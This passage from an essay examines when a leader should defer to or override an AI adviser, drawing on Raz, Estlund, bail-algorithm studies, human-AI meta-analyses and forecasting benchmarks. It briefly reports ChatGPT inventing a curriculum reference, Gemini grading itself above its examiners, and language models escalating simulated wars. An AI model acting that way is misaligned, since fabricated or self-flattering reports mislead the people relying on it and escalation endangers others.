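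Pielke thought that only some decisions need a broker. When a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so a reliable forecast more or less settles what to do. Facts do much less to settle a dispute about abortion, because the two sides want different things. The release case resembles the tornado at a forecast of 10%, when both leaders in the example would delay, but is closer to the abortion dispute at 3%.

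### Knowing better and being in charge

A leader who admires her adviser might want to defer to it on how much each consideration should count, as well as on forecasts. If it forecasts better than she does, it may also be better at judging how much an attack on strangers should matter. Two philosophers offer ways to think about this that support different answers.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz asked when one person should treat another's instructions as binding. Under his *normal justification thesis*, it is normally right to do so when following the instructions would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than trying to follow those reasons yourself. The instructions should then replace your own weighing of those reasons. If you treat the instructions as one more consideration, you count the same reasons twice and lose some of the benefit of a better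 judge.

An adviser has no right to give the executive instructions, but when she defers to its verdict she treats it much like an instruction. Raz's view supports her deferring if the adviser helps her to act on her reasons. Those reasons include what she owes to strangers, whether or not she cares about them. If an attack deserves a weight of 50 and she would give it 20, Raz's test favours an adviser that uses 50.

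It is hard to know when that is so. A company can check an adviser's forecasts against what happens, at least for the option it takes, but nobody has a list of correct weights to compare with the adviser's. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example. Releasing an AI model is less obviously one, because the executive would be insisting on her independence at other people's risk.

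In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund gave the name *expert/boss fallacy* to the inference that someone who knows better therefore has the right to rule. He granted that some people know better than others what a government should do, and his answer to such a person was, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund held that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, but people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. He still cared about accuracy, and defended democracy partly because it tends to produce better decisions than chance would.

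Strictly, Estlund's objection applies only to an adviser that rules, and an adviser does not rule if the leader may reject its verdict. But a leader's decisions bind or endanger other people, who can ask why the adviser's weights should govern them. How well the leader can answer depends on what kind of leader she is.

An elected official has the most to lose by deferring on weights. Suppose a minister must decide whether to ban the release of models like the one in the example, and voters may have chosen her because she cares more than her opponent about safety, or about growth. On Raz's view, she may take the adviser's forecasts, and even its verdicts, if they help her serve the public better. Estlund would say that the adviser's accuracy does not give it the voters' permission. The minister can reply that the voters gave her permission and she used it to adopt the verdict, but that reply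 is weak if she never found out which weights she was adopting.

The law often supplies the weights an *appointed official* should use, in place of her own. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards. On Raz's test, the agency's head would do better to follow an adviser that applied the statute than to follow her own sympathy for struggling factories. The fact that elected legislators chose the weights is also a decent answer to Estlund. But the statute requires an "adequate margin of safety" and does not specify how wide it must be. Where the law leaves such a gap, an official who defers to a verdict lets the adviser make a choice that the legislators left to her.

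A chief executive gets her authority from the company's owners, through its board. If they want good results and the adviser produces them, Raz's test supports deference on most commercial questions. Estlund's objection has little force there, because investors can sell their shares and employees can leave. The strangers who would suffer in an attack can't opt out, and they chose neither the adviser nor the executive. Estlund's question therefore applies to her own judgment as much as to the adviser's verdict, and doesn't justify preferring her own weight of 20 to an adviser's 50. It is instead a reason for the strangers to want a government they elected to set the bar.

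### Telling the adviser what matters

The executive could keep somebody else's weights out of the verdict by giving the adviser her own. If she counts an attack as 50 times as bad as a six-week delay and the adviser forecasts a 3% chance of an attack, the expected harm from an attack is 1.5 times the harm of the delay, so the verdict is "delay". Jeffrey allowed for this, since he thought a scientist could either give the doctor and the vet the same probability or make a separate decision for each. Few human experts have time to make a separate decision for every client, but an AI adviser could do it for thousands of leaders in a day.

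This is a good answer when the outcomes are few and familiar. It is less good for the release case, where "a serious attack" could mean that a bank's website fails for an afternoon or that patients die because a hospital loses its records. Those outcomes need different weights, and so do breaking a promise to customers and losing a market to a less careful competitor. The executive would have to supply a long list of numbers, many for things she has never had to compare.

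The adviser could instead try to infer her weights from her past decisions. Suppose she once delayed a release when the forecast chance of an attack was 3% and once went ahead when it was 1%, and a delay would have been equally bad each time. Her choices imply that she counts an attack as between 33 and 100 times as bad as the delay. At a new forecast of 2%, the answer depends on whether her figure is above or below 50, and her past decisions don't show which.

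Even this assumes she believed the forecasts. If she thought the 3% was really 6%, her decision to delay shows only that she puts the figure above about 17. And if she deferred to the adviser in her past choices, the adviser will learn little from them except the weights it was already using.

She may not even have settled weights to report. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described experiments in which people compared two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and one with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but set a higher selling price for the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them.

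Something similar could happen to the executive as she reads the four pages. That morning, she might have said that an attack would be 20 times as bad as the delay. Then she reads that the most likely target is a hospital whose staff could not switch to paper records, and 50 times seems closer. If the forecast chance of an attack is 3%, that changes her decision from release to delay. An adviser that asked for her weights in the morning and returned a verdict in the afternoon would have told her to release.

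This is a strong reason to read the brief, but it doesn't prove that the later number is better. The adviser chose to include the hospital, which may have reminded her of something she had overlooked or may have moved her only because it is vivid. She can check by reading an equally concrete account of what customers would lose in six weeks and then asking herself whether she still believes in 50.

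## When a human override makes decisions worse

After reading the four pages, the executive will sometimes disagree with the adviser's verdict. She has the authority to override it, but her overrides will improve her decisions only if enough of the verdicts she rejects are wrong.

Take decisions with two options, one right and one wrong, where every mistake costs the same. An AI adviser is right in 85 of 100 such decisions. The leader overrides 20 of its verdicts and adopts the other 80. Each time she overrides a wrong verdict she gains a right decision, and each time she overrides a right one she loses a right decision. If *w* of the 20 verdicts were wrong, the number of right decisions is:

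85 + *w* − (20 − *w*) = 65 + 2*w*

Suppose an AI adviser is right on 85 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a leader overrides 20 of its verdicts at random. About 3 of those 20 verdicts would be wrong, because the adviser errs 15% of the time. She would correct those 3 and reverse about 17 that were right, leaving her with about 71 right decisions instead of 85.

| Adviser's errors among the 20 overrides | Right decisions out of 100 |
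|---|---|
| 3 (what chance would give) | 71 |
| 6 | 77 |
| 10 | 85 |
| 15 (every error the adviser made) | 95 |

Suppose an AI adviser gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 decisions and gets 15 wrong. A leader overrides 20 of the verdicts, 6 of which were wrong. She has caught twice as many errors as she would by chance, but she has also reversed 14 correct verdicts, so she ends up with 8 fewer right decisions than if she had adopted every verdict. To break even, 10 of the 20 verdicts she overrides would have to be wrong.

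If a leader overrides *k* verdicts and a share *e* of them are wrong, the number of right decisions changes by *k*(2*e* − 1). The *break-even rule* follows: overriding helps only when more than half of the overridden verdicts are wrong.

The rule gets harder to satisfy as the adviser improves. An adviser that is right 95 times in 100 makes only 5 errors, so a leader who overrides 20 of those 100 verdicts will end up with fewer correct decisions. Even if she catches all 5 errors, she will also overturn 15 correct verdicts, leaving 85 correct decisions.

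Improving on the adviser's verdict is also harder when there are more than two options. In the release case, the executive may know that "delay" is wrong without knowing which alternative is right. If she finds the right alternative with probability *s* when the verdict is wrong, the share of overridden verdicts that must be wrong for her to break even rises from 1/2 to 1/(1 + *s*). If she finds it half the time, her overrides improve decisions only if the adviser is wrong in more than two thirds of those cases.

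An executive can't measure for herself whether her overrides make decisions worse, because she never sees what the rejected option would have brought. The evidence on overrides comes from fields where researchers can count the right answers, and how far it applies to strategy is a separate question.

### When one mistake is much worse than the other

Let *c* be the cost of a mistaken override and *m* the cost of mistakenly adopting a verdict, each measured against the right choice. Overriding then pays when:

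*e* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

With equal losses, this again gives one half. Now suppose the adviser says "release" to the leader who counts a serious attack as 50 times as bad as a six-week delay, and that, as before, six weeks of work would certainly prevent the attack. If she delays when there would have been no attack, she loses 1 unit. If she releases and the attack happens, she loses 50 units instead of the 1 she would have lost by delaying, a difference of 49. Her break-even share is therefore 1/50, or 2%, the same threshold she would use if she had only the forecast.

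So she can gain from overrides that are nearly all mistaken. If she overrides 20 "release" verdicts and only one of those releases would have led to an attack, she loses 19 units to needless delays and saves 49 by preventing the attack. She ends up 30 units better off, even though she makes 67 right decisions instead of 85.

On the same numbers, overriding "delay" is very hard to justify. A mistaken override now risks the attack, so overriding is worthwhile only if more than 98% of such delays are needless. At a 3% chance of attack, 97 delays out of 100 will be needless, and the leader should still accept every one. After a long run of uneventful delays, she may well conclude, quite possibly wrongly, that her adviser is too cautious.

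If the adviser already uses the leader's weight of 50, it will say "release" only when it estimates the chance of an attack at below 2%. The verdict then already accounts for how terrible an attack would be, so that is no reason to override it. She needs some reason to think an attack is more likely than the adviser estimates.

### Formulas and broken legs

Psychologists compared human judgment with mechanical rules long before AI advisers existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians predicted people's behaviour better than a formula that combined a few facts in a fixed way. He found about twenty studies comparing the two on questions such as how students would perform, whether parolees would reoffend and which patients would recover. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

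William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than human experts. Depending on the analysis, it was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The two were close in the rest. The studies covered short forecasts about individuals that were later checked against outcomes.

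Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. The formula gives a high chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an acquaintance knows that he has just broken his leg. The broken leg is *private information*, a relevant fact that the leader has and the adviser lacks.

The acquaintance's private information is unusually good. She is sure of the fact, and it nearly settles the question, so when she overrides the formula, the formula will be wrong far more than half the time. Most of what people know about a case is weaker than this. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they spoil more predictions than they correct. When there are only two possible answers, these clinicians fail the break-even rule because the formula was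 right in more than half of the cases they overrode.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Bail hearings offer a large test of whether people can recognise the exceptional cases in which they should override an algorithm. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence, then recommends release or detention. The judge may override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to use such a tool.

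A judge who jails more people will see less misconduct even if she predicts badly, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 70% of defendants, for example, they asked what would have happened had the court released the 70% whom the algorithm rated safest. A judge who overrode the algorithm only because she wanted to be stricter or more lenient would perform as well as the algorithm. The comparison therefore measures how well she predicts misconduct, separately from how strict she wants to be.

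The other problem was again that the outcome of the rejected option is unknown, since nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient judges released some defendants like those whom strict judges jailed. Angelova and colleagues used the behavior of those released defendants to estimate how the jailed ones would have behaved.

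On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail. An executive who has just read about an attack on a hospital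 could likewise overreact to a low risk.

A judge would have struggled to tell from her own career which group she was in. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Bail decisions are easier to evaluate than most because the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who jailed or freed someone for another good reason would look mistaken in these figures. No law gives the executive in the release case a single aim, so researchers could not study her decisions this way.

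In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to following the advice less often.

### People and AI together

Bail is only one task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

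They measured each gap in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. On this scale, 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| People with AI, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the people | +0.46 |
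| Whichever was better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

AI advice helped people, but on average an organisation would have done better by leaving the task to the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. When the AI was stronger, human involvement reduced accuracy.

One experiment in the pool, which used the same set-up for several tasks, shows how this happens. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. For every hundred reviews, people who overrode the AI introduced four more errors than they corrected. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the same kind of AI 73%, and the two together 90%, so people corrected 17 more errors per hundred photographs than they introduced.

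Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain both results. If they are right, a leader who knows little about a subject will struggle to make up for it by choosing carefully when to override the AI, because choosing well requires knowing the subject.

Results varied widely around the average, and the experiments were often artificial. Many participants were online workers paid to label pictures or text. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that accuracy scores can mislead when rare errors do a lot of damage, and that it may be worth keeping people involved if they catch those errors. This happened with the 20 delays, where accuracy fell but the leader still gained.

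*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these experiments also predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers, so the figures may not describe work with current systems. Still, as AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and human involvement did the most damage on tasks where the AI alone was stronger.

People might do better if they could learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told any participants whether their answers were right. The typical study gave people about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. People and AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone when there was feedback (+0.12)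 and did worse when there was none (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a gain when people also got feedback (+0.30) and a loss when they did not (−0.31). Berger and colleagues warn that the studies being compared also differed in other ways, and that none varied feedback on purpose. If they are right that feedback caused the difference, an AI adviser's explanations may persuade leaders without helping them learn when to doubt those explanations, because leaders get prompt feedback on few of their large decisions.

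### Doctors and radiologists

Research in medicine looks more encouraging at first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, reports that most found benefits from pairing clinicians with AI, but that they usually measured short-term task performance and seldom patient outcomes. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a separate meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the pair outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

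Trials with language models also show that a doctor who has AI help doesn't necessarily do better than the AI alone. In a 2024 randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who used it gained little of that advantage.

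The team's next trial, published in 2025, is closer to a leader's work because its 92 doctors had to decide what to do for a patient rather than work out what was wrong. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it. They no longer did worse than GPT-4 alone, but they didn't do measurably better either. The scores measured agreement with a guide written by experts, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

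Newer systems appear to have widened the gap. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which an AI system correctly diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. They discount the result heavily because the journal picks extraordinary cases, the physicians were generalists who could not use a search engine or ask a colleague, and the test came from a company with an interest in the outcome. Even so, the test illustrates how hard the break-even rule is to meet when there are many possible answers. If a doctor can find the right diagnosis in one of every five cases that the AI gets wrong, her overrides improve accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than 83% of the cases she overrides.

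Unlike doctors reading a written case, radiologists have information about the patient that the AI never sees. In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested whether this information helps by varying whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's background. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average unless they also had the background information. In some circumstances, the predictions made their diagnoses worse. That is odd, because radiologists are free to ignore predictions they doubt.

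### Counting the same evidence twice

One explanation is *correlation neglect*, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly rest on the same facts. For example, a person might read the same news story in two papers and feel twice as sure of it.

An invented example shows how an override can spoil a good decision. An executive must judge whether a model has reached the danger threshold, and for simplicity both mistakes are equally bad. She starts at even odds. The engineers' report raises the odds that it has to 3 to 1. Then an outside tester phones to say that he tried hard to produce the dangerous behaviour and failed. She judges that this should cut the odds by a factor of four, to 3 to 4. That is a probability of 43%, so she rightly concludes that the model has probably not reached the threshold.

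Before she announces this, she asks the AI adviser, which has processed the engineers' report but has no information about the phone call. It puts the probability at 75%. If she treats that as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by three again, which raises them to 9 to 4, or 69%, and she changes her mind. The adviser's estimate was sound but gave her no new evidence. She has counted the report twice, so it outweighs the phone call, which only she knew about.

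Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, have worked out mathematically when this happens. Let *v*(*H*) be the most that a person could cut her expected losses by making perfect use of her own information *H*, and *v*(*H*, *A*) the most she could cut them with the AI's information *A* as well. What the AI can add is the difference:

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*H*, *A*) − *v*(*H*)

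The value that AI advice adds to what a person already knows, *v*(*A* | *H*), is never negative, because a perfect reasoner can always ignore the advice. Real people lose some value by combining the advice badly with their own knowledge. When that loss is larger than *v*(*A* | *H*), the advice makes their decisions worse, even if it contains some new information.

The outcome depends on the *overlap*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When the overlap is low, people decide better with advice even if they count the shared information twice. When it is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a much better AI helps. When it is high, having a person decide with AI advice is never the best arrangement. As the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone.

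In all three situations, a good enough AI eventually does best by itself, but this conclusion depends on people never getting better at using advice. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a loss, but the two leaders in the release case disagree about that.

In the release case, the executive's four pages come from the same material the adviser has read, so if her reading of them agrees with the verdict, she should be hardly more confident. This is one reason for her to form a view before she sees the verdict. What she knows from elsewhere deserves more of her attention than what she and the adviser have both read.

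### Too much trust and too little

People can go wrong by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Psychologists call over-reliance on machines *automation bias* and under-reliance on them *algorithm aversion*. Much of the writing on military AI is about automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume, with little evidence, that commanders will approve whatever a targeting system recommends.

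Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both errors among future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. A supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then gave a recommendation, and the cadets could keep or change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022.

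In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for performance in practice rounds. Cadets also sensibly changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% otherwise), and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them.

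The reported rates of rejecting correct advice, 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public, are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. The cadets' percentages cover 516 trials, which is about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% with an AI). So the total seems to include cadets who had the right answer from the start, received matching AI advice, and kept their answer.

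The advice in the experiment was also wrong about as often as it was right. Someone who ignored all of it would have done no worse on average, so we can't use the results to estimate how much stubbornness harms decisions when the adviser is right 85% of the time. They are better evidence that military training, or something that goes with it, can reduce over-reliance.

A study of people closer to real operations found evidence of aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a close replica of an AI system that armies use to choose targets. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who ran the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, says participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human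 intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information behind the recommendation. The researchers found no sign of automation bias.

The rule for errors with unequal consequences would recommend caution about killing civilians. But that caution doesn't justify giving the same information less weight when it comes from a machine, unless the participants had reason to think the machine was less reliable. However, the study measured willingness to approve a strike, and a low approval rate is not in itself a mistake, because an officer is right to reject a machine's bad recommendation.

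Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits. He also writes that an AI system could produce fifty targets a day, while a human process might find a hundred in a year. An officer who would question a recommendation in an experiment might be far less likely to question the fortieth one in an afternoon.

Whether people tend to follow or override advice also varies by job. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Advice to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, possibly because judges expected less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended leniency. Many of these judges may have been right to follow the advice, but fear of blame is a poor basis for deciding when to follow it.

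### When the executive should override

If the adviser forecasts better than the executive in the release case and uses her value weights, she fits most of the description of someone whose override would reduce accuracy. She has read only part of the material the adviser read, and she has only twenty minutes. She has also had little feedback on earlier decisions of this kind, so she has had few chances to learn where the adviser tends to go wrong. If she feels that "delay six weeks" is too cautious after reading the four pages, that feeling is not a decisive fact that the adviser lacked.

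Suppose instead that the head of the safeguards team told her in the lift that half his engineers are leaving on Friday. The adviser's verdict assumed that six weeks of work would prevent an attack. If the work would now only halve the chance, even the leader with a weight of 50 should release at a forecast of 3%. (It may also be a reason for a longer delay, which she would have to compare with both.)

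She could tell the adviser this and ask again. If the verdict changes, she has improved the decision without an override. If it doesn't, she can ask why the adviser gives the departures less weight than she does. She can't pass on some information, such as a regulator's confidential warning or her doubts about whether a colleague is telling the truth, and an override may be the only way to use it.

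Her judgment can also improve accuracy on questions where she would beat the adviser without its help, as the people did with the birds. She may know better than any system how her board will react to a delay, or whether her engineers will finish in six weeks. And if the adviser has given too little weight to a catastrophe, her overrides can be worthwhile even if most of the releases she stops would have been fine.

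When all errors do about equal harm, a leader who overrides an AI adviser more often is claiming to be better at spotting its mistakes. If the adviser is right in 85 of 100 verdicts, a leader who overrides 20 of the 100 must catch at least 10 of the 15 errors to avoid making decisions worse overall, while one who overrides 2 needs to catch only one.

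## Whether an AI adviser is more accurate on strategy

The case against overriding the adviser assumed that it is right in 85 of 100 verdicts. Researchers can measure this kind of accuracy for bail hearings or bird photographs. But a leader can't work it out from her own experience for decisions such as releasing a model, because she will never make nearly enough of them.

### Three hundred and fifty decisions

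Suppose one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and that someone can later mark every verdict right or wrong, which is a generous assumption. After 20 verdicts from each, the worse adviser still has about a 30% chance of scoring at least as well as the better one.

Statisticians planning a comparison usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. On those terms, the number of verdicts they need from each adviser is:

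*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the advisers, so detecting a small gap takes a very large sample.

| Better adviser is right | Worse adviser is right | Verdicts needed from each |
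|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60% | about 1,470 |
| 70% | 60% | about 350 |
| 80% | 60% | about 80 |
| 90% | 60% | about 30 |

A leader who makes ten comparable decisions a year, and puts each to only one of the two advisers, would need about 70 years to tell the adviser that is right 70% of the time from the one that is right 60% of the time. If she puts every question to both, and they disagree on only one in five, she would need about 155 questions. That would still take more than fifteen years, and the AI company will have replaced the model many times by then. She also never sees the result of the option she rejects, so she could not score many of the verdicts.

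A very large gap in accuracy would take fewer decisions to detect, as the last row shows. But nobody has a record of even 30 release decisions with agreed right answers. Claims that AI is better at strategy therefore rest on its skill at other tasks that resemble strategic advice.

### Forecasts

Forecasting is the best of these substitutes, because researchers can ask hundreds of questions and wait for the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

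In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026 several systems had scores that the institute could not statistically distinguish from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models that search for recent news and break each question into smaller ones. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that this system even ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

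"Cannot distinguish" is a weaker claim than "equal", because there may be too few resolved questions to show a difference. The comparison also relies on predictions the institute last collected from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to object, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

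Forecasters answering the market questions are also given the current market price, so they can do well by staying close to it. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than this price by 11 August and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came close. If Dominus is right, these scores are weak evidence of how either would do on a question that no market has priced, such as what will happen if a company releases a particular model this afternoon.

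In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. They earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in, by his estimate, under 150 hours. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the contest covered only four months. In February, Metaculus (2026) had reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

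Despite these reservations, AI now seems to be about as good as very good human forecasters at short-range questions with clear answers, and it is far cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from an AI firm costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Mantic, another AI forecasting firm, has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

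### Why the release question is harder

The executive wants to know what will happen if she releases the model and what will happen if she doesn't. Such questions are called conditional forecasts, unlike ordinary questions such as "What will oil cost in August?" When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved but still trail the best superforecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an account of conversations with those experts.

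An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead an executive. Suppose companies mostly delay a release when the tests have gone badly. Delayed models may then cause more attacks than models released on time, even if every delay made an attack less likely. An adviser that predicted "if the company delays, an attack is more likely" could be accurate, but the executive would be wrong to treat that as a reason not to delay, because the prediction doesn't measure the effect of the delay itself.

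Researchers at the institute are studying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, then compare the outcomes. This is a clever way to test whether an AI can tell causes from coincidences, though applying results from a game to an AI company will take some further argument.

Her question is also about AI, where forecasters have done unusually badly. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Some experts regard these misses as one large piece of bad luck, since AI abilities tend to rise together. Others suspect that the forecasters' favourite method, which starts from how often something happened in the past, fails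 in a field that changes this fast. If they are right, an adviser that relies on past incidents may underestimate what an attacker could do with the new model.

### Examinations and war games

Strategy schools grade people on something closer to judgment. In February and March 2026, staff at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that its senior officers take after their core courses. Examinees answer broad questions, such as how the United States should keep hostile powers out of the Western Hemisphere, and examiners then press them with follow-ups.

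*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that all four chatbots passed the examination. Claude averaged an A and the others a B+, and none of them had the course materials. The examiners graded how well each answer combined ideas from different courses, how strategic the thinking was and how clearly it was expressed. They could not test the recommendations in practice. Passing therefore shows that a chatbot can discuss strategy as a senior officer would, but it does not show whether the chatbot or the officer chooses well.

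Only eight examiners took part, and all of them knew they were questioning an AI. For a leader, some of the problems they noted would outweigh the reassurance from the grades. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini gave itself two As and an A−, while the examiners gave it B, B and B+.

The college has also watched officers use AI in war games. In July 2025 a team asked Donovan, a system that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but required resources the team didn't have. The players noticed half an hour into the game, and one still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) say in *AI Command and Staff* that the plan nearly made the team lose the game.

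In another exercise that month, trainee strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems cannot, by design, produce an idea that nothing in their data has prepared them for. Two games are weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially with a model that was already a year old, and Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal. Because the trainees also missed Taiwan, the omission doesn't show that people are better at this. The trainees' final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first suggestion, so at least one of the two misjudged escalation, but the exercise doesn't show which.

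The same difficulty affects a better-known study from 2024, in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes abruptly. This is a good reason to be nervous about such systems near weapons, but the study doesn't show how often the models decided correctly, because a simulated war has no established right decisions to compare theirs with.

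### Advice and results

A field experiment in Kenya came closest to measuring whether AI advice leads to better results. Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to receive either an adviser built on GPT-4, available through WhatsApp, or an ordinary business guide. They then followed the owners' revenues and profits for several months. Comparing the two groups is Holland's second way of dealing with the missing outcome.

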